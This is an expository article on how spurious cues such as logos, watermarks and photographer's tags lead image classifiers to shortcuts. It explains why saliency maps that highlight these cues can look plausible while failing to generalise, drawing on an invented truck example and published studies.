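# Plausible explanations that do not generalise: how logos and other spurious cues make saliency maps look trustworthy

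## Saliency maps, spurious cues and a worked example

A saliency map, which some papers call a feature attribution map, scores each pixel or region of an input image by its importance to a model's output. It usually appears as a coloured overlay, with red marking high scores. People use these maps to check whether an image classifier bases its answers on sensible evidence.

That check can fail because image collections often contain spurious cues, which are input features that correlate with the label in the data at hand but have no stable connection to what the label means. A brand logo can be one. If a model relies on the logo, a saliency map that highlights it is accurate. People may also see the logo as a good reason for the answer, even though it is no longer evidence for the label when the photos come from another source.

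### What a classifier learns from labelled photos

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label, such as "truck" or "car". To build one, developers collect photos, label each one correctly, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the scores, until the scores fit the labels.

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, works through the smallest possible case. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and so gets a raw score $z = w^\top x + b$. A squashing function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A loss function then condenses the model's errors into one number, which grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. Training repeats one step many times over: work out how the loss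 would change with each weight, and nudge each weight in the direction that lowers it. For this unit the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\sigma(z_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $n$ is the number of photos and $y_i$ is 1 for a truck and 0 for a car. Only two things enter the sum, the error on each photo and the value of the feature in that photo. Whether $x$ stands for a load bed or a painted emblem makes no difference. If it turns up mostly where the truck probability is still too low, its weight goes up.

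Practical classifiers stack many layers of such units, and the early layers build features out of raw pixels. Training selects among those features by the same kind of step, and the result can be quite far from what the developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data shows that shape is the rule the researchers wanted,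 and test images from the same source cannot distinguish the three rules either.

A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on. A common example is grass, which appears in most photos of cows. It therefore usually predicts "cow", but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

Networks often rely on a worse feature even when a better one is available. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) points to earlier work in which networks used simple spurious features because the more informative ones were more complex to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise lists cases where a network came to depend on the less predictive of two features, and offers a theoretical account that traces this bias to the networks' nonlinearity. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes part of the mechanism. The spurious feature lets the model fit most of the training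 examples correctly and confidently, so the loss on those examples flattens out and little gradient remains to push the model towards the features that define the class. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a stronger result for a toy task in which the true label depends on whether two inputs differ. In that task, the spurious feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it.

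Birchfield's textbook includes a demonstration with a planted cue, a mark the experimenter adds to images of one class so as to know which shortcut the model has learned. It uses two networks trained to tell small photos of cats from photos of automobiles, with 300 training images per class. In one network's training set, every automobile photo had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in its top left corner. The other network, the control, was trained on the unaltered photos.

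| | Test photos without the square | Test photos with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | 86.5% right | 83.5% right |
| Model trained with the square | 63.0% right | 98.0% right |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the square kept the second network from learning most of what it could have learned about cats and automobiles. This is an extreme case because the square was on every automobile and no cat, and real cues are seldom so reliable.

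### How a saliency map is made

The oldest of the methods in common use today starts from the slope of the score with respect to the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take a trained network, an image $I_0$ and a class $c$ with score $S_c(I)$, and compute how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k \,|w_{ijk}|$$

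Here $M_{ij}$ is the map's value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $k$ runs over the three colour channels. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The plain gradient can miss a feature that raised the score, because the slope is zero if the score has already levelled off at the image in question. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix this. The method adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline, typically a black image, to the actual photo, then multiplies the sum for each pixel by the change in that pixel's value between the two images.

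*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score. A pixel can also receive negative relevance, which marks it as evidence against the class.

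Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds feature maps, small grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these slopes into one weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which software stretches to the size of the photo.

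The remaining family of methods hides parts of the image and records how the classifier's score changes. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens the photo with many random masks and runs the classifier on each masked version. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the photo into patches of similar pixels and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the patches still showing, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The patches with the largest positive coefficients form the explanation. Neither method needs access to the inside of the network.

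These are different measurements, even if the pictures look alike. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent, and maps of the same prediction often disagree.

### The trucks and the logo

In this invented example, a developer wants a classifier that tells trucks from cars. The developer has 1,000 photos from a dealer's catalogue and 1,000 street photos, and each set is half trucks and half cars. The dealer stocks mainly one maker's trucks and mainly other makers' cars, so that maker's logo appears on 90% of the catalogue trucks but only 10% of the catalogue cars. In the street photos, the logo appears on half of the trucks and half of the cars.

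The catalogue's data are confounded, meaning that a cue is more common in one class than in the other for reasons unrelated to the task. Here the reason is the dealer's choice of stock, which has nothing to do with what makes a vehicle a truck. A crude rule would label an image "truck" if the logo is there and "car" if it isn't.

| Source | Trucks with logo | Trucks without | Cars with logo | Cars without | Rule is right |
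|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Street | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Both | 700 | 300 | 300 | 700 | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |

The rule does no better than a coin toss on street photos, but it scores 90% on catalogue photos, so a developer who tests only on catalogue photos would have little reason to suspect a problem. The pooled figure of 70% hides this difference.

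Birchfield's formula shows that the catalogue alone causes the first increase in the logo's weight. Let $x$ be 1 when the logo is present and 0 otherwise, and start the single unit with all its weights at zero, so that it gives every photo a truck probability of 0.5. A truck with the logo then contributes −0.5 to the sum, and a car with the logo contributes +0.5. The catalogue photos add up to $450 \times (-0.5) + 50 \times 0.5 = -200$, and the street photos add up to zero. Dividing the total by 2,000 photos gives a slope of −0.1, so the first training step raises the weight on the logo. The street photos begin to counteract this increase only once the weight has grown, and a unit that received only the logo would settle at a truck probability of 70% for every photo that shows it.

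A logo that is right 70% of the time could still matter a good deal to a real network, even though the network can also use load beds, cab shapes and wheels. Networks tend to rely on features that are simple to learn, and a logo is small, flat and nearly identical from photo to photo, whereas a load bed's outline changes with every camera angle. A network can also combine features, for example by giving the logo weight only where the background looks like a showroom, and there the logo is right nine times in ten. Whether a particular network did learn the shortcut depends on the network and its training, and can't be determined from accuracy on the pooled photos.

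Suppose the developer picks a catalogue photo of a truck, seen from the side with the logo on its door. The classifier labels the photo "truck" with high confidence. The saliency map shows a bright red patch on the logo, a faint glow along the edge of the cab, and almost nothing elsewhere.

A viewer might well find this map convincing. The answer is correct, so there is no error to explain. The red patch lies on the vehicle and not on the showroom floor, which fits a common expectation. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the influential pixels to correspond to the object's location. Anybody who associates the maker with trucks can also easily connect the logo to the answer. With a coarse method like Grad-CAM, the patch would probably spill over onto the door around the logo, and the viewer might not notice that a logo is involved. Even a viewer who did notice it would see a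 logo on a door as part of the truck, whereas Birchfield's white square in the corner of the picture would look wrong to almost anyone.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example of the same reaction. Google's Inception network misclassified an acoustic guitar, giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard. The researchers wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even when the top answer is wrong, because it shows the classifier behaving reasonably. They may be right about the guitar, since electric guitars have fretboards in any setting. The logo on the truck would earn the same trust, even though trucks elsewhere may not carry it.

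The problem also occurs outside the invented truck example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists classifiers that relied on photographers' tags and hospital identifiers. *SLANT* (2024) searches for logos that large vision-language models wrongly associate with a label.

### Four questions about one map

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Only people's responses can show how plausible a map is, although many studies instead measure how much the map overlaps with the regions people would mark themselves. Viewers would probably find the map of the truck convincing.

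Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or truthfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. It does not depend on viewers' opinions. Testing it requires an experiment on the model, such as painting over the logo and checking whether the truck score drops. The map might be wrong here, and the network might have used the shape of the cab instead of the logo.

A feature is valid if its connection to the label holds in all the settings where the model is meant to work. Whether the logo is valid therefore depends on facts about the world and the classifier's purpose, so inspecting the network cannot establish it. The table above shows that the logo is not a valid feature for a classifier meant to work on the street.

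An explanation generalises to the extent that it still holds for other images, or for models trained on other parts of the data. A faithful map can fail to generalise. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) deliberately damaged networks with noise and with wrong training labels, and found that a standard fidelity score hardly changed, because a map can show a bad strategy as accurately as a good one. In the truck example, one could train a second classifier on the street photos alone and test it on the same catalogue truck. Nothing in its training data would have led it to rely on the logo, so a faithful map of its decision should highlight some other part of the truck.

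## When a logo is a valid feature and when it is a shortcut

A feature $x$ is valid for a label $y$ if $P_e(y \mid x)$ is the same in every setting $e$ where the developers want the model to work. Here, a setting is a source of photos, and $P_e(y \mid x)$ is the share of images with label $y$ among those in setting $e$ that show feature $x$. The feature must also be informative, meaning that this share differs from the share among images without the feature. The truck logo is not a valid feature because 90% of the catalogue photos with the logo show trucks, but only 50% of the street photos with the logo do.

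Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because the share also changes when trucks become rarer. Suppose a load bed is visible on 95% of trucks and 2% of cars. If half of all vehicles are trucks, about 98% of the vehicles with a load bed are trucks. On a road where only one vehicle in twenty is a truck, the figure drops to 71%, and nobody would call load beds spurious for that reason. Bayes' rule separates the mix of vehicles from the evidence:

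$$\frac{P_e(\text{truck}\mid x)}{P_e(\text{car}\mid x)} = \frac{P_e(\text{truck})}{P_e(\text{car})}\times\frac{P_e(x\mid\text{truck})}{P_e(x\mid\text{car})}$$

The last fraction measures the evidence the feature provides. For the load bed, it is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 on both roads. For the logo, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the catalogue and 0.5/0.5 = 1 on the street, where the logo provides no evidence. A fair comparison between settings therefore keeps the mix of labels fixed.

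In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call a signal spurious if it predicts the output but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the task's data. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, which has no clinical relevance to the patient's age. This definition doesn't mention settings, so a developer can apply it with data from only one source. But no calculation can settle whether a connection is "meaningful", and Adebayo and colleagues accept that the decision ultimately takes domain expertise.

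### Badges, counterfeits and hospital tags

The two definitions give the same answer for most features, including the badge on a car when the task is to name the car's maker. The link is meaningful because the maker fits the badge at the factory, and it holds in a showroom as well as on the street, although owners sometimes remove badges. Only the badge is valid for this task, not every logo in the picture. A van with another company's logo in an advertisement on its side would fool a classifier that responds to logos anywhere. If the task changes to telling trucks from cars, the same badge becomes spurious, unless the maker builds only trucks, in which case it is valid until the maker launches a car.

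It is harder to tell a valid feature from a shortcut when a classifier has to distinguish genuine handbags from counterfeits. The presence of the logo is nearly worthless as evidence, because counterfeiters copy it on purpose. Its details, such as the spacing of the letters or the quality of the stitching, may be excellent evidence, because they depend on who made the bag. That connection is meaningful but may still be unstable, since counterfeiters improve and may correct a detail that exposed last year's fakes. A saliency map can't show whether the model used the stitching or only the presence of a logo, because it would mark the same patch of leather in both cases.

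The definitions can disagree in the other direction for the hospital tag. Suppose one hospital in a network runs an arthritis clinic, so that most knee X-rays with its tag show arthritis, year after year. For a model used only within this network, the tag passes the probability test. Adebayo and colleagues would still call it spurious, because it has no bearing on the condition of the knee. A doctor who wants to know what the X-ray shows would probably agree, and would already know which hospital the patient had visited. But for a program that sorts a mixed archive by hospital, the tag is the best feature in the image.

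A developer needs a feature to be stable, but nobody can measure stability in a setting that has not yet supplied any data. The best available substitute is knowledge of how the images and labels were produced. It gives a reason to expect that car badges will keep working, that a detail of the stitching will eventually stop working, and that the hospital tag will fail if the clinic moves. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) reaches much the same position from practice, noting that whether a characteristic is an artefact or a harmless feature often depends on domain knowledge and on how people expect the model to behave.

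### The photographer's tag on horse pictures

"Clever Hans" in that title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its examiner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses it to mean relying on a shortcut.

The best-known case in image classification also involves horses. It comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos labelled with 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two classifiers on it. One was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses small patches of an image into a long list of statistics. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much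 larger photo collection. They were compared on average precision, which for horses is a score that rewards ranking the horse photos above the others. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% on horses and the deep network 81.6%. Across all 20 classes, the deep network was well ahead, at 72.1% against 60.0%.

In maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was concentrated on a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse images had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), this was because the benchmark's makers collected the photos by automatically crawling Flickr, where horse pictures often had copyright marks.

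Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photo. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. They took this to mean that the model relied mainly on the tag, an interpretation that researchers challenged in 2026. The model must also have used other cues, since four fifths of the horse images have no tag. By clustering many maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it relied on hurdles and on the horses themselves as well. The tag would be a valid feature for finding photos that need a licence, but its value as evidence of a horse depends on which photographers happened to upload to Flickr.

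Nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade, and it could not show up in the test scores because horse photos in the test set also had the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people who checked the data looked at the horses and ignored the corners of the photos.

They attribute the deep network's better behaviour partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, which had given it robust features for animals. The Fisher vector model also computed separate statistics for different areas of the picture, which made it easy to put weight on one area. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that VGG16, a deep network trained on the same benchmark, also had high relevance on the horse tag, even in a version of the map designed to leave out uncertain relevance.

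A cue does not have to be common for a classifier to learn it as a shortcut. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) added watermarks to 10% of the horse images in a training set of horses and zebras, or 5% of the whole set. The classifier still learned the shortcut, and for some horse photos, changing only the watermark changed its answer to "zebra". A rare cue can matter if it reliably indicates the label when it appears, and every image with a planted watermark in this training set was a horse.

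### The watermark on cartons

ImageNet's "carton" class has a similar flaw. Many of its training photos have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the centre, and often also a web address or date in the bottom right corner. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a widely used version of VGG16 uses the characters to predict "carton".

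In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) asked how far the problem extends beyond cartons. They copied 998 ImageNet photos and added a watermark of seven random characters at a random position in each copy, with separate sets for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and for numerals. They ran 20 standard networks on the originals and the copies. For each of the 1,000 classes, they used AUC to measure how well the class score alone separates marked from unmarked photos. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked photo gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 means that the watermark makes no difference.

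Chinese characters had a much larger effect than the other scripts. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has any special connection to writing. In the GoogLeNet network, 285 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. For the other scripts, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", which normally have text on them, so Bykov and colleagues see nothing wrong with the response. The same network can therefore use text as valid evidence for "book jacket" and as spurious evidence for "broom".

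The figure of 285 is based on AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny but consistent rise in the scores is enough to produce a high AUC even if the model's answer never changes. Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of the effect on answers. Adding a transparent Chinese watermark to ImageNet's validation photos lowered performance by 10.6% on average, a large drop for a mark that leaves the object in plain view.

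### Searching for spurious logos

People found the horse tag and the carton watermark by examining models and data that already contained them. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues) instead starts with a large collection of logos and searches for the ones that push a model towards a chosen label. Most of its experiments use CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and captions on the web. CLIP can measure how well any picture matches any piece of text, so it can classify photos by comparing them with phrases that name the possible labels.

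The researchers built the stock of logos from Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned web images, some of which show only a logo. They used CLIP to score every image against a set of phrases that describe logos, added up the scores, and kept the top 1%, or about 87,000 images. In a sample of 200, about 2% were not logos.

They then pasted each logo $a$ into the top left corner of every photo $x$ in a test collection $D$, and computed

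$$\text{Spurious}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} P\big(M(f_a(x)) = T\big)$$

where $f_a$ is the pasting, $M$ is the model and $T$ is the target label, such as "traffic light". The score is the average rate at which the model gives the target label once the logo is there. The researchers ranked all the logos by this score and kept the top 50.

A high score does not prove that a logo is spurious, since a logo that contains a drawing of a traffic light should raise the score for "traffic light". Deciding which logos are valid takes human judgement, even if the rest of the search is automatic, so one of the researchers went through the top 50 by hand and removed the valid ones. This took less than two minutes per label.

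The researchers tested four target labels on ImageNet: traffic light, parachute, iPod and starfish. For "traffic light", the search found logos that combine the colours of the signals, and for "iPod" it repeatedly found the Apple logo. As the researchers pasted more logos into the images, up to one in each corner, CLIP's accuracy over all of ImageNet fell substantially. Precision for the target label (for example, the share of the model's "iPod" answers that were correct) fell further, in some cases close to zero. Logos picked at random from the collection had little effect.

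The Apple logo is a good test of the definitions. It is related to the label "iPod" because Apple puts it on iPods, but Apple also puts it on phones and laptops, and a logo in the corner of a photo may have nothing to do with the object in the middle. The logo is strong evidence that a device comes from Apple but only weak evidence that it is an iPod. Treating it as spurious for "iPod" seems right, though someone who saw only a saliency map of a real iPod with the logo highlighted could reasonably disagree.

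A logo is more clearly a shortcut when a model uses it to choose adjectives for people. A photo of a face offers no valid evidence of greed, so any feature that a model uses for this label is spurious. The researchers took face images from two collections and had CLIP choose between opposites such as "innocent" and "criminal", using 12 pairs of adjectives. They searched for logos that raised the rate of the negative word. The Adidas logo, for example, led the model to classify a person as greedy. With more logos in the picture, the average rate of negative answers approached 100% for two versions of CLIP on both collections. The logos also had this effect on LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images, when the researchers asked it whether a person was greedy or generous.

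These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the 50 most effective logos out of 87,000. Random logos had a weak effect, which suggests that most brands in most photos do little harm. The search shows that damaging logos exist for a given label, but not how often they cause wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Artefacts in models trained without labels

CLIP is a foundation model, a general model on which developers build many specialised ones. If it relies too heavily on logos, the models built on it may do so too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) examines this problem in several image models that learn without task labels. These models turn each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. The paper uses BiLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance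 propagation that divides the similarity score of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image.

One of their findings is close to the invented truck example. Some ImageNet photos of garbage trucks have a textual logo in the lower left corner, and this logo contributed much of the similarity CLIP computed between two such photos. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same picture, responded to the truck itself. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of each model to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and tested it on 400 photos, both as they were and with a similar logo pasted into every one. They ran a similar test with 16 kinds of fish, because photos of some species often show a person holding the catch. For the fish, they compared results on the full test set with results on the photos that contain people, reweighted so that no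 species dominated.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, photos with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

With the logo in place, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and 55.1% of its mistakes (43 out of 78) were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. When the researchers removed the five internal feature maps that responded most strongly to text, accuracy with the logo rose back to 85.0%, which is good evidence that the text features were responsible for the drop.

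The fish results are less clear. SimCLR's accuracy was just as low on photos without people (78.4%), so the drop in the table does not by itself show that people in the photos were the cause. Here too, the errors are better evidence. In more than 70% of their mistakes on photos with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins predicted one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the model trained with labels.

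Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a real version of the hospital tag. They built a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on PubMedCLIP, a medical model derived from CLIP. All the positive X-rays came from a mixed public collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive X-rays depended on written annotations. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy overall and got every NIH image right. On the GitHub images its accuracy was only 75.2%, and it wrongly classified 40% of the COVID-negative cases (10 of 25) as positive. With so few images the exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast with the NIH images is hard to attribute to chance. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from BIFOLD, the researchers'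 institute in Berlin, says that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

Kauffmann and colleagues describe their work as the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. However, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detection model it covered. These models look for unusual images without labelled examples. Kauffmann and colleagues add evidence on foundation models, where one flaw can spread to many applications.

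### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence concerns models that are now several years old, and *SLANT* warns that a model's associations with logos may change when developers retrain it on newer web data. *MiMu* (2025) compares backgrounds and watermarks as shortcuts for transformers, the type of network behind most current vision-language models, and rates watermarks as weak ones. *SwordBench* (2026), by contrast, reports substantial losses of accuracy from text watermarks in classifiers built on CLIP and on two other image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. But *SwordBench* deliberately put a matching watermark on the training images of each class, and its main test kept only the pairs of class and watermark with large losses. This shows that classifiers built on these models can still learn the shortcut when the training data contain it. Neither experiment tests how strongly the chat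 models of late 2026 react to a logo that nobody planted.

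## Plausibility, or why an explanation convinces

A saliency map exposes a logo shortcut only if somebody looks at the map and objects to it, and whether anyone objects depends largely on how plausible the map is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness. Their paper is about language models, but researchers who study image classifiers use the same two terms, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) builds on the distinction. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model is right.

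Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep people's opinions out of any test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People who say a map looks right are comparing it with their own idea of how to do the task.

### Ratings and overlap scores

The direct way to measure plausibility is to show people saliency maps and ask how reasonable they look. This takes time, so researchers often use software to compute how well each map matches a marked region of the image. People mark the important part of each image once, or researchers reuse outlines drawn for another purpose.

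Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, use two common scores. Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

Here $H$ is the set of pixels inside the human marks, and $S$ is the set of pixels with scores above some threshold on the map. The result ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel on the map. If that pixel lies inside $H$, the image counts as a hit, and the score for a test set is the share of images that are hits.

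In a 100 by 100 pixel photo, the catalogue truck with the logo on its door might fill 3,000 pixels. After thresholding, only the saliency map's red patch on the logo might remain, covering 150 pixels. The intersection is then 150 pixels and the union is 3,000, so IoU is 0.05. The pointing game counts a hit, because the brightest pixel lies on the truck. Its accuracy could be 100% over all 450 catalogue trucks with the logo, even if the classifier ignored everything else about them.

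The low IoU does not by itself show that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. A map that marked a 150-pixel wheel would also score 0.05, and a wheel is at least part of what makes something a vehicle. Blurring the map raises the score without changing the classifier or its shortcut. If a coarse method spreads the logo's patch over 900 pixels, 800 of them on the truck, IoU rises to 800/3,100, or 0.26.

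The regions people mark as relevant are not a reliable record of what they use to recognise a scene. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance for classifying it. They put the object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group needed fewer segments to recognise the scene when a network had ranked them than when people had, because the network's choice included more of the context.

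Müller and colleagues also list three possible causes of low overlap between human marks and a model's map: the model may use unsuitable parts of the image, the map may misrepresent what the model used, or the people may be wrong about what matters. The overlap score alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

### When a logo reassures and when it gives the model away

Plausibility and the quality of a model can come apart in several ways, and only some of them involve a bad map.

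| What the model uses | What the explanation marks | How it looks to people | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logo on the truck's door | The logo | Reasonable | They trust a shortcut |
| A white square in the corner | The square | Wrong | They find the shortcut |
| A logo on the truck's door | The whole truck | Reasonable | They trust a shortcut and see no trace of it |
| The word "problems" in a positive review | The word | Wrong | They reject a valid feature |

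When an explanation highlights the logo on a truck's door, people may supply the missing reason themselves. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they predicted the reviewer's opinion. Participants made up explanations for why those words mattered, and it is much easier to think of a reason why a truck maker's logo on a truck would matter.

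A map that marks Birchfield's white square looks absurd, which is useful to anyone checking the model, but an overlap score would penalise the map for it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes this point with a model that recognises cats by the grass around them. A map that marks the grass correctly shows what the model relies on, but it may get a low plausibility score.

A map can also mark the whole truck while the classifier uses only the logo. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier, produces similar images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites it as a plausible "explanation" that may have nothing to do with how the model predicts. A developer who compared the whole-truck map with the accurate map of the logo, and chose the one that overlapped more with the truck, would pick the map that hides the shortcut. Jacovi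 and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Only an experiment on the model could reveal the problem, however carefully the judge studied the explanation.

Unlike the truck logo, a cue can look implausible and still hold on new data. Qu and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews per category. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Among car products, "fit" predicted a negative review. Qu and colleagues explain that customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. These associations also held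 on reviews that the classifiers had not seen in training. Those reviews came from Amazon too, so the words might not work elsewhere, but the explanation for "fit" gives a reason to expect that it would.

Qu and colleagues then tested whether people could come to understand such words. They assigned 300 participants to six versions of an interface, each with a different combination of aids. Participants who saw only a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word could name the right label, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining the chart with example reviews or with typical phrases around the word gave the best results. The classifier was the same throughout, so plausibility depends partly on what else the viewer knows. A chart of how often the logo goes with trucks, drawn separately for the catalogue and the street, might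 well make a convincing map look suspicious.

A highlighted logo is therefore most likely to mislead when it lies on the object, the answer is correct, and the viewer has no reason to doubt the link between brand and label. If any of these conditions is missing, the logo can become a warning. A viewer who knows how the dealer chooses stock may immediately object to the map of the catalogue truck. One who doesn't may still notice the problem when the classifier labels a car with the truck maker's logo "truck", because the red patch, though in the same place, now looks like the cause of an error. If the classifier follows the logo, it makes this error on 50 cars in the catalogue and 250 in the street photos. A developer who looks only at maps of correct answers will miss all of them.

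### The case for plausibility as a criterion

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They draw on a systematic review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative evaluation, 62 (34.3%) measured plausibility, making it the most popular of twelve criteria. The review also reports that several papers warn against confusing plausibility with correctness.

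Judging saliency maps by their plausibility seems natural because people judge each other's explanations this way. Jin and colleagues reply that this works between people because listeners assume that the stated reasons had something to do with the decision and that good reasons go with good decisions. With software, somebody has to test both assumptions. The first fails for the edge detector, whose map has nothing to do with the model's decision, so a plausible map need not make a model more transparent.

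The claim that plausible explanations are easier to understand is more defensible, and Jin and colleagues partly accept it. People can follow an explanation that marks what they would have marked. But Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility is not the only way to make an explanation clear. In their example, a classifier distinguishes bees from flies, and a mask over an unexpected part of the insect is puzzling until a short text describes the marked features. They offer this as an illustration, not an experiment, but Qu and colleagues' results with example reviews suggest the same conclusion.

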